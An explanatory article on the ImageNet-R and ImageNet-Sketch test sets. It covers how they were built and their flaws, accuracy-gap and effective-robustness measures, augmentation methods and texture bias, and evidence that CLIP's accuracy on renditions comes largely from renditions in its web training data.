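# Accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: how image classifiers came to recognise renditions and sketches

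## The two test sets and how the accuracy gap is measured

Researchers use two sets of labelled images, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, to test whether a classifier that recognises objects in photographs also recognises them in renditions, which are depictions other than ordinary photographs. ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 classes of object, including paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures, tattoos and embroidery. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of 1,000 classes. Classifiers trained only on photographs lose most of their accuracy on both sets, while models trained on images and captions from the web lose far less.

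Both sets take their classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images held out for testing. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how ImageNet's makers found candidate images by entering terms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, into several image search engines. They told their annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", but some renditions were still included. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran automatic style classifiers over the training set and labelled at least 0.4% of it as renditions, or 1.2% with a looser threshold. That is roughly 5,000 to 15,000 images, so the training set contains very few drawings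 or toys. Testing a model trained on ImageNet on renditions therefore involves distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on.

Renditions lack cues that photographs provide. A photograph of a dog shows its fur, its colour and perhaps a lawn in the background, while a line drawing shows little besides its shape. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of tortoises and sea turtles. People mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea, so a classifier can often tell the two apart from the background alone. When Wang and colleagues tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on sketches, it labelled a stethoscope as a hook and an Afghan hound as a mop. They suspect that it had responded to a curve in the first drawing and to the strands of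 fur in the second. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

People cope much better with renditions than classifiers do. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites 1988 work by Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju, which found that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, and later studies in which chimpanzees recognised shapes in line drawings. Still, a low score on renditions does not establish that a classifier's problem is recognising shape. A plush lobster has a misleading texture, and a cartoon changes an animal's proportions as well as its surface.

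### The models under comparison

This research uses three kinds of classifier, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) groups 103 public models in the same way. The largest group, 67 models, was trained only on ImageNet's labelled images. Another 14 models were first trained on a larger collection, in some cases billions of images (pretraining). Their developers then either continued the training on ImageNet (fine-tuning) or fitted only a new final layer to its classes. The remaining 22 are image-text models like CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its own caption from the web produce similar lists, while an image and another image's caption produce dissimilar ones. To classify a picture, the tester writes a sentence for every class,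 such as "This is a photo of a goldfish", and picks the class whose sentence has the list most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on the labelled set. The tester also chooses how to word the sentences. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is a photo of a…" for ordinary ImageNet images and "This is a sketch of a…" for ImageNet-Sketch, which gives the model a hint about style that a classifier trained on ImageNet never receives.

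### Building the two sets

ImageNet-Sketch came first. Wang and colleagues wanted a collection of sketches that matched ImageNet class for class, and the largest existing one they mention covered only 345 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each class, limited the results to black and white, and started from 100 images per class. They then deleted irrelevant images and images of similar classes by hand. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies. They give the total as 50,000, or 50 for each class, the same as in ImageNet's validation set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count 50,889 images in the version they used.

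For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 images covering 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They left out the other classes because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are hard to find, and because some classes are too similar for annotators to tell apart easily, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers in cartoons. They chose the 200 classes, mostly animals, foods, instruments, vehicles and household objects, partly so that a wrong answer would be an egregious error. The images come mainly from Flickr searches that combine a class with a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk picked out the pictures that showed the object, and graduate students then removed images with a wrong label or more than one labelled object.

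Neither team made its test images by altering ImageNet photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call this kind of distribution shift natural. They call a shift synthetic when researchers add blur, noise or an artificial painting style to existing test images.

### Flaws and overlap

The two sets overlap because Hendrycks and colleagues included line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch in ImageNet-R. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches for each of the 200 shared classes, so these drawings make up at most about 10,000 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images. Even a smaller share would make a model that does well on one set more likely to do well on the other, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate collections would be.

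Hendrycks and colleagues also found defects in the drawings they borrowed from ImageNet-Sketch. They left out horizontally mirrored duplicates, images that were entirely black, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. These defects remain in ImageNet-Sketch. The flipped and rotated copies mainly inflate the image count. A drawing and its mirror image are hardly two separate trials, so the classes filled up with copies provide less information than their 50 images suggest. Because ImageNet-Sketch uses all 1,000 classes, it also has the terrier problem that Hendrycks and colleagues avoided, and some of its drawings may not contain enough detail for anyone to choose between two similar breeds.

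Not every image is a rendition, either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled a random sample of 1,000 images from each set by hand:

| Test set | Clear renditions | Ambiguous | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 859 | 119 | 22 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 937 | 14 | 49 |

Samples of this size estimate the share of renditions to within about two percentage points. The labelling rule counted an image as natural if it kept the fine-grained texture of the real object, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. Under that rule, a tattoo with much of the arm visible, or a sculpture with real objects around it, is ambiguous. Both meet the standard for ImageNet-R set by Hendrycks and colleagues, who deliberately searched for tattoos and sculptures, so the 119 ambiguous images are not necessarily mistakes.

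The natural-looking images, 4.9% of ImageNet-Sketch, affect the scores of weak models more. AlexNet classified 12.0% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly in the test by Wang and colleagues. If it recognised the natural-looking images at its rate on ordinary photographs, about 57%, they would account for nearly three of those twelve percentage points. The same images would hardly change the result for a model that scores 60% on sketches.

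### The baseline: ImageNet-200

The accuracy gap is the simplest measure of how much a change of style lowers a classifier's accuracy. It is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images minus accuracy on the shifted test set, over the same classes. For ImageNet-Sketch, the ordinary images are the full validation set, since both cover all 1,000 classes. For ImageNet-R, the fair baseline is ImageNet-200, the validation images of its 200 classes. Those classes are easier to tell apart than the full thousand, so a classifier does much better on them even without a change of style.

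The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a mid-sized convolutional network and the usual reference model in this field, correctly classifies 76.1% of the full validation set, 92.1% of ImageNet-200 and 36.1% of ImageNet-R. The gap between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-R, which contain the same classes, is 56 points. Measuring from the full validation set would give a gap of only 40 points, because the 200 selected classes are easier than the full set. For the same reason, scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch can't be compared directly.

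Treating the gap as a failure of the classifier assumes that a perfect classifier would have no gap. Taori and colleagues state this assumption, which requires that people have checked the labels of both test sets. ImageNet only roughly meets this requirement. Guo compared its validation labels with a complete relabelling by human annotators and found 11.1% of them wrong, or 15.7% when compared with an older relabelling that used a different procedure. A perfect classifier would therefore lose points on ordinary ImageNet too, and differences in labelling may account for a few points of any gap, but gaps of 40 or 50 points are too large to explain this way.

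### Effective and relative robustness

A gap still mixes two things, how good a model is in general and how well it withstands the shift. More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, without anybody having tried to make them robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measure a model against what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on ordinary images and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted set. Its effective robustness is

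ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that a baseline model with ordinary accuracy x typically reaches. To find β, Taori and colleagues take only standard models, meaning those trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set with no technique aimed at robustness. There are 78 of them among the 204 models in the study. Taori and colleagues plot the two accuracies of each model against each other and fit a straight line. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model above it does better on the shifted images than its ordinary accuracy accounts for.

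Before fitting the line, Taori and colleagues convert every accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The step from 90% to 95% is longer on this scale than the step from 50% to 55%, which reflects that the last errors are the hardest to remove. They found that this scale gave the best straight-line fits. The line is logit β(x) = a · logit(x) + b, and converting back from logits gives β(x) as a percentage.

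The baseline line and both models in the following example are invented. Suppose the line has a = 1 and b = −ln 12, so the shift divides the odds of a correct answer by 12.

- Model A scores 90% on ordinary images and 50% on renditions. Its ordinary odds are 9 to 1. Divided by 12 they become 0.75 to 1, which is an accuracy of 42.9%. Its effective robustness is 50 − 42.9 = 7.1 points.
- Model B scores 95% and 55%. Its ordinary odds are 19 to 1, which become about 1.58 to 1, or 61.3%. Its effective robustness is 55 − 61.3 = −6.3 points.

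Both models have an accuracy gap of 40 points, but A is above the line and B is below it. This means that A does better on renditions than a typical model with the same ordinary accuracy, and B does worse. B is still the better choice for labelling drawings because it recognises more renditions than A. Effective robustness helps researchers find out what causes robustness, but it does not rank models by usefulness.

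A training technique can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both test sets, if the drop in ordinary accuracy lowers the expected score on the shifted set by more than the actual score falls. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f is the original model and f′ is the same model with the technique applied. This is the change in accuracy on the shifted set. They consider a technique useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

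Adversarial training shows why the raw gap is not enough. The method trains a model on images with small alterations, chosen to make the model fail, so that it learns to withstand them. Hendrycks and colleagues included a model of this kind in the comparison in which they also tested data augmentation and larger models. During its training no pixel value could change by more than 4 steps out of 255. They report error rates; converted to accuracies, the results are:

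| Model | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 points |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 points |

The accuracy gap can shrink even when a model gets worse at recognising renditions. Adversarial training reduces the gap by 12.5 points, but it raises the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 68.6%, a relative robustness of −4.7 points. The gap shrinks because accuracy on ordinary photographs falls much more, by 17.2 points.

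Adversarial training can still improve accuracy on renditions. Taori and colleagues tested another adversarially trained model, with added layers that suppress noise in the network's internal signals. On ImageNet-R, it had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, which means it recognised more renditions than the model it was derived from. However, it too was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images.

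## Data augmentation and larger models in classifiers trained on ImageNet

Researchers developed adversarial training to resist deliberate attacks, so any help it gives with renditions is a side effect. Other methods are based on the view that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mostly by texture, the fine repeated detail of a surface such as fur or brickwork. On this view, renditions are hard to classify because they replace that texture with ink, paint or plush.

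### Texture bias

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first showed people and four convolutional networks (CNNs) objects reduced to black silhouettes or edges, and the networks did much worse than the people. As they point out, the networks had never seen such pictures in training, and this unfamiliarity alone could have caused the errors.

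They therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images in 16 categories. These images look more like photographs but combine conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. Researchers call this percentage the shape bias.

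Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and its top five predictions included the right class for 70.0% of ImageNet images. An outline drawing provides little usable evidence to a classifier that relies on such small patches.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this account. They object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue. They also argue that a network's choice between conflicting cues doesn't show which cues it needs in ordinary pictures. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a smoothing filter suppressed texture, but only 28% when they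 cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts.

However, the two treatments were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that smoothing of this kind left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The comparison therefore can't rule out a large role for texture. On either account, classifiers would have trouble with renditions, since a cartoonist redraws an animal's eyes and paws as well as its fur.

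### Early remedies on ImageNet-Sketch

Wang and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch together with a training method meant to improve accuracy on it, patch-wise adversarial regularisation. They attach a small extra classifier to an early layer of the network, where each position carries information about only a small patch of the image. This side classifier tries to name the object from one patch at a time. Meanwhile, the main network learns to minimise

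L_class − λ · L_patch,

where L_class is the loss (a measure of error) of its final answer, L_patch is the average loss of the side classifier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The early layers thus learn to discard clues that give away the class from a single patch, and the network has to combine information from across the image.

Wang and colleagues took a trained AlexNet and trained it for five more passes through ImageNet with the penalty. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose only slightly, from 12.0% to 13.1%. The new network correctly labelled 1,617 drawings that the original had got wrong, but mislabelled 1,098 that the original had got right. Its new mistakes included labelling keyboards with missing keys as crossword puzzles.

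Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, altered training images by passing them through a single convolutional layer whose weights are random and change every time. Each output pixel is a random weighted sum of the pixels around it, so colours and fine patterns change, but shapes larger than the filter remain. The filter is between 1 and 7 pixels wide, and the network receives the unaltered photograph half of the time. Training also includes a consistency penalty, which grows as the network's predictions for three versions of each image move away from their average.

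With random convolutions, AlexNet reached 18.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. Xu and colleagues compare this with 17.6% for an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues made by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. These scores don't isolate the effect of each method, because Xu and colleagues trained from scratch, while the patch-wise penalty and the stylised training both fine-tuned an existing network, which helped their scores. The plain AlexNet that Xu and colleagues trained scored only 10.3%, so random convolutions added 7.8 points, compared with about one point for the patch-wise penalty.

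Stylised training shows the network artificial paintings, so a gain on renditions could come from familiarity with painted surfaces. But random convolutions use no artworks and do about as well on sketches, which suggests that disrupting texture is enough to help.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

Random convolutions and stylised training are forms of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images with their original labels. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two other forms on ImageNet-R.

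AugMix, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, applies several short random sequences of simple operations to a photograph, such as shifting it, reducing its number of colour levels and inverting its bright pixels. It then blends the results with each other and with the original. Xu and colleagues adopted this blending for random convolutions, along with AugMix's consistency penalty.

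DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced with ImageNet-R, works as follows:

1. Take a network whose output is itself an image. Hendrycks and colleagues used one built for image compression and one that sharpens low-resolution pictures. Normally, the output looks much like the input.
2. Damage the network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero, reversing their signs or rearranging them.
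3. Pass a training photograph through the damaged network and distort the signals between its layers as well. The result usually still shows the object, but with strange colours and surfaces.
4. Save the result with the photograph's original label, and repeat for the whole training set with new damage from time to time.
5. Train the classifier on the original photographs and both distorted sets together.

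The image networks don't need to be trained. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced both with untrained networks with random weights, ResNet-50 scored 42.4% on ImageNet-R, compared with 42.2% using the trained ones.

The results for ResNet-50, converted from error rates to accuracies, are:

| Training | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Change on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 36.1% | – |
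| Random pixel noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | +1.8 points |
| Stylised images | 91.1% | 41.5% | +5.4 points |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | +5.0 points |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | +6.1 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | +10.7 points |

Together, the two methods reduce the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on ImageNet-200 barely changes, from 7.9% to 8.0%. The combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, so the methods seem to help in largely different ways. The 10.7-point gain on ImageNet-R is the relative robustness. Since accuracy on ImageNet-200 hardly changes, neither does the accuracy expected on ImageNet-R, and almost the whole gain also counts as effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues put at 10.2 points. The combination passes both of their tests for a useful technique, but accuracy is still 45 points lower on ImageNet-R than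 on ImageNet-200.

### Larger models, self-attention and more labelled photographs

Larger networks also do better on renditions. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, and its error on ImageNet-R is 58.7%, a gain of 5.2 points. It is also more accurate on ordinary photographs, so part of this gain may simply reflect a better classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues report several models with almost the same ordinary accuracy, which makes it easier to separate the two effects:

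| Model | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 92.9% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-50 with self-attention | 93.0% | 36.8% |

Self-attention modules are added to a convolutional network to help it relate distant parts of an image. ImageNet-21K is the larger collection from which the standard ImageNet classes come, with about 14 million labelled images in 21,000 classes. Adding self-attention to ResNet-50 or pretraining it on ImageNet-21K improves its accuracy on photographs about as much as AugMix or a larger network does, but barely helps with renditions. The error on ImageNet-R is 63.2% with self-attention and 62.8% with ImageNet-21K pretraining, compared with 63.9% for the plain model. In larger networks, self-attention raised the error.

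The figures in the Hendrycks study alone aren't enough to determine whether larger models do better than their ordinary accuracy predicts, because they don't include the baseline for that prediction. It can be roughly estimated from the effective robustness values that Taori and colleagues report, which are 10.2 points for ResNet-50 with both augmentations and 11.2 for the larger ResNeXt-101 with both. Subtracting these from the models' accuracies on ImageNet-R (46.8% and 52.1%) gives an expected accuracy of 36.6% for a model with 92.0% on ImageNet-200 and 40.9% for one with 93.9%.

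Based on its 93.2% accuracy on ImageNet-200, ResNet-152 should reach about 39% on ImageNet-R, but it scores 41.3%. By this estimate, higher accuracy on ImageNet-200 accounts for about half of its gain over ResNet-50. ResNeXt-101 without augmentation also beats its expected score by about two percentage points, and ResNet-101 by less than one. Size may therefore have a small effect of its own, but the excess could also be chance, because the estimates come from a line through only two data points and ordinary models scatter around it. The augmentations have a much larger effect and still help in a bigger network, raising ResNeXt-101 from 42.5% to 52.1%.

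A second study also found a weak result for ImageNet-21K. Taori and colleagues reported that several ResNets trained on ImageNet-21K, or on 100 million images from Flickr, had effective robustness close to or below zero on ImageNet-R. Adding more training images is evidently not enough to improve robustness. Both studies tested convolutional networks from 2020 or earlier, so the finding may not apply to newer designs. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures helped far more, but Instagram contains many renditions, which may explain the gain.

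### The dispute over natural shifts

Taori and colleagues studied 204 models, 86 of which used a robustness technique, and concluded in their main analysis that such techniques offered "little to no improvement" on natural distribution shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues cited their own results on ImageNet-R as clear evidence against this view, since ImageNet-R is a natural shift and augmentation helped on it.

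Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test sets. The seven natural shifts in the main analysis consist of photographs and video frames, including a newly collected version of ImageNet's validation set (ImageNetV2), everyday objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet) and photographs chosen because ResNet-50 had misclassified them. None of the seven consists of renditions or sketches, so the objects mostly keep their natural texture. Making a network less dependent on texture can therefore do little to improve its accuracy on these sets.

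Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to their tests and confirmed the benefit of DeepAugment with AugMix on renditions. They found no effective robustness from DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. AdvProp, which adds adversarially altered images to ordinary training, had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R without extra training data, at 57.8%. Its effective robustness was lower, at 7.5 points, because it started from a network that was more accurate on photographs.

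Hendrycks and colleagues also found a limit to augmentation. They trained classifiers to recognise types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from street photographs taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 27.2% on new images from these countries to 56.7% on images from France. On the French images, the error rate was 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. French shopfronts differ in architecture and layout, and changing an image's texture doesn't reproduce those differences. The two teams' results are therefore compatible, because augmentation can help with renditions without helping with every kind of distribution shift.

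### Shape bias and newer training methods

If texture bias causes the failure on renditions, models with a higher shape bias should recognise more of them. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, checked this with 48 versions of ResNet-50. All had the same architecture and had seen only ImageNet, so the differences come from training. Six of them show the range:

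| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's newer recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| DINO (mostly without labels) | 18% | 75.3% | 30.2% | 18.8% |
| Standard | 21% | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| NoisyMix (augmentation) | 32% | 77.1% | 45.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 46.8% | 32.6% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% |

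Shape bias is a poor guide to accuracy on renditions. PyTorch's newer recipe lowers shape bias slightly but raises accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than five points. A model trained only on stylised images has a shape bias close to the human level but does worse on both test sets than the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Among models without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation between shape bias and average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of stylised photographs. Among adversarially trained models, accuracy peaked at a shape bias of about 50% and then fell. Xu and colleagues had earlier found that blending random convolutions with the original image raised AlexNet's shape bias from 48% to 55% but lowered its accuracy on sketches from 18.1% to 16.9%.

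These results weaken the simple version of the texture hypothesis, that relying more on shape always improves recognition of renditions. They fit a looser version, that a network benefits from having several kinds of cue to fall back on. The 2020 combination of DeepAugment with AugMix still has the highest accuracy of all 48 models on both test sets, although the newer recipes are up to 4.5 points better on ordinary photographs.

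Recent augmentation methods are harder to compare with these. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) uses attribution, an estimate of which parts of an image a prediction depends on, to guide changes to the training images. Some of its tests use models trained on only 100 ImageNet classes, and it lists 19,000 images for ImageNet-R instead of 30,000, so its scores shouldn't be put in the same table.

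Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, train classifiers on new pictures from text-to-image generators. They use generators that other developers have compressed to run in a few steps. This compression tends to make the pictures less varied, so they retrain the first step to restore the variety. A ResNet-50 trained only on pictures from one such generator labelled 8.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Retraining the generator's first step raised this to 34.2%, still less than half of what standard training on real photographs achieves. Accuracy on photographs also doesn't establish how well such pictures prepare a classifier to recognise renditions. The generators learned from images outside ImageNet, so a classifier trained on their pictures draws indirectly on that data too.

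## Pretraining on web data: how much of CLIP's gain comes from seeing renditions

Pretraining on pictures from the web raises accuracy on renditions far more than any augmentation method does. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet with one first trained to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The Instagram pretraining raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.5% to 75.8%. DeepAugment with AugMix raised the ImageNet-only network's accuracy to just 52.1%.

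Hendrycks and colleagues warned against taking this as evidence of robustness, since they had no reason to think anyone had removed Instagram's many renditions from the training data. Without examining those pictures, they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this model. They pointed out that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, whose makers tried to exclude renditions, had hardly helped. But the Instagram collection is about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of renditions from the effect of size.

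### CLIP's scores

CLIP raises the same problem, because OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and captions from the web and never released them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list the scores of one of OpenAI's models, ViT-B/32. Its image network is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and relates them to each other through self-attention. They also list a copy trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The table compares both with the standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

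| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 63.4% | 69.2% | 42.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 62.9% | 73.5% | 49.4% |

OpenAI's model is 13 points worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images but 33 points better on ImageNet-R and 18 points better on ImageNet-Sketch, so better general accuracy can't explain its advantage. Its effective robustness is even greater than these differences, because a typical ImageNet-trained model with the same 63% accuracy on ordinary images would score lower than ResNet-50 on both of those test sets.

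### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss used as the training objective. They ruled out size because earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

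To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. For 94% of the images, this text includes the name of the class. They called this dataset ImageNet-Captions and trained two kinds of model on the same pictures, one using the captions and CLIP's training method, the other using the class labels.

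The best CLIP model trained on these captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. These scores are low partly because the training set is small. The models trained on captions followed roughly the same line as those trained on labels, so captions alone added no effective robustness. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but left the models on the same line. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

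A second experiment removed most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. YFCC-15M contains nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images with exactly one match, and fine-tuned the network on them as an ordinary classifier, with the matched names as labels and no language model.

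This classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and captions. It averaged 18.8% over the shifted test sets, and CLIP averaged 19.9%. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although it had used labels for only 11% of the images.

The other two possible causes, prompt wording and contrastive training, did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred ways of wording the prompts, including random words around the class name. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and other contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

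Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's gain comes mainly from its training distribution, meaning the kind of images it learns from. They attributed the benefit to the greater diversity of those images, which could help in two ways. More varied photographs might teach a model what an object looks like in general, so that it also recognises a drawing of it, or the training images might include drawings.

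### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested part of the second explanation in 2023. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in LAION, but only about 35% of those with no close match. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the matches helped, since a sketch without close matches may also be unusual and hard to recognise.

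They therefore removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. To measure the similarity s of two images, they passed both through an existing CLIP model and compared the resulting lists of numbers. For each test sketch t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > max s(t, y), where y ranges over ImageNet's training images.

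Researchers took a version of LAION without near-duplicates, about 200 million images, and removed every image that resembled a test sketch more closely than the nearest ImageNet image did. They also added ImageNet's training images to the collection.

The rule removed 8.3 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images stayed at about 68%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score about 14% on sketches. CLIP had originally beaten this prediction by about 36 points, and the removed images accounted for only about five of them. In a similar test for ImageNet-R, removing 5.7 million images lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

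Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images closely resembling the test images are not the main reason for CLIP's performance. They did not claim to have tested CLIP on an unfamiliar style, since many drawings remained in the training data. Removing all of them would have required a reliable way to decide what counts as a drawing. They doubted that anyone could define this clearly, and mentioned tattoos and small sketches on objects in photographs as difficult cases.

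### Removing the renditions

In 2024 some of the same researchers built such a classifier. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the term "domain contamination" for training data that contains images in a test set's style, as distinct from the test images themselves or near-copies of them. The 2023 procedure had dealt only with the copies. They ran the new classifier on the data left after removing close matches to all the test sets and found at least 11 million renditions.

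They built the filter as follows:

1. One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, using the texture rule described earlier for the test sets.
2. They trained several automatic classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and chose the best one for natural images and the best one for renditions. Both start from an existing CLIP model.
3. They made both classifiers strict enough that 98% of the images selected from a validation set were correct.
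4. They applied them to the same 200 million LAION images. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They left out the remaining images, nearly two thirds of the total, because the classifiers could not place them with enough confidence.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on mixtures of the same size. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, for example by removing natural-looking images from ImageNet-Sketch. The results below are averages over several cleaned sets. The rendition average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from DomainNet, which has images of 345 object classes in six styles.

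| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The number of training images, the network and the training method were the same, so they can't explain the difference. The experiment also shows why the 2023 result was misleading. Removing 8 million close matches lowered accuracy only a little because the model could still learn from millions of other renditions.

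An estimated 8% to 14% of the random LAION images, or about 4.5 to 8 million, are renditions. Yet CLIP trained on the random images recognised renditions almost as well as CLIP trained on the mixture with 13 million renditions. The first few million renditions may therefore provide most of the benefit, although the random images also include many ambiguous pictures, such as photographs with large drawn elements, which could help too.

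Domain contamination explains only part of CLIP's robustness. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, its effective robustness was much lower. Both results fit Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training images matter most. Training on varied web photographs improves robustness on other photographs, but CLIP's high scores on renditions depend largely on having seen renditions.

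### What photographs alone can teach

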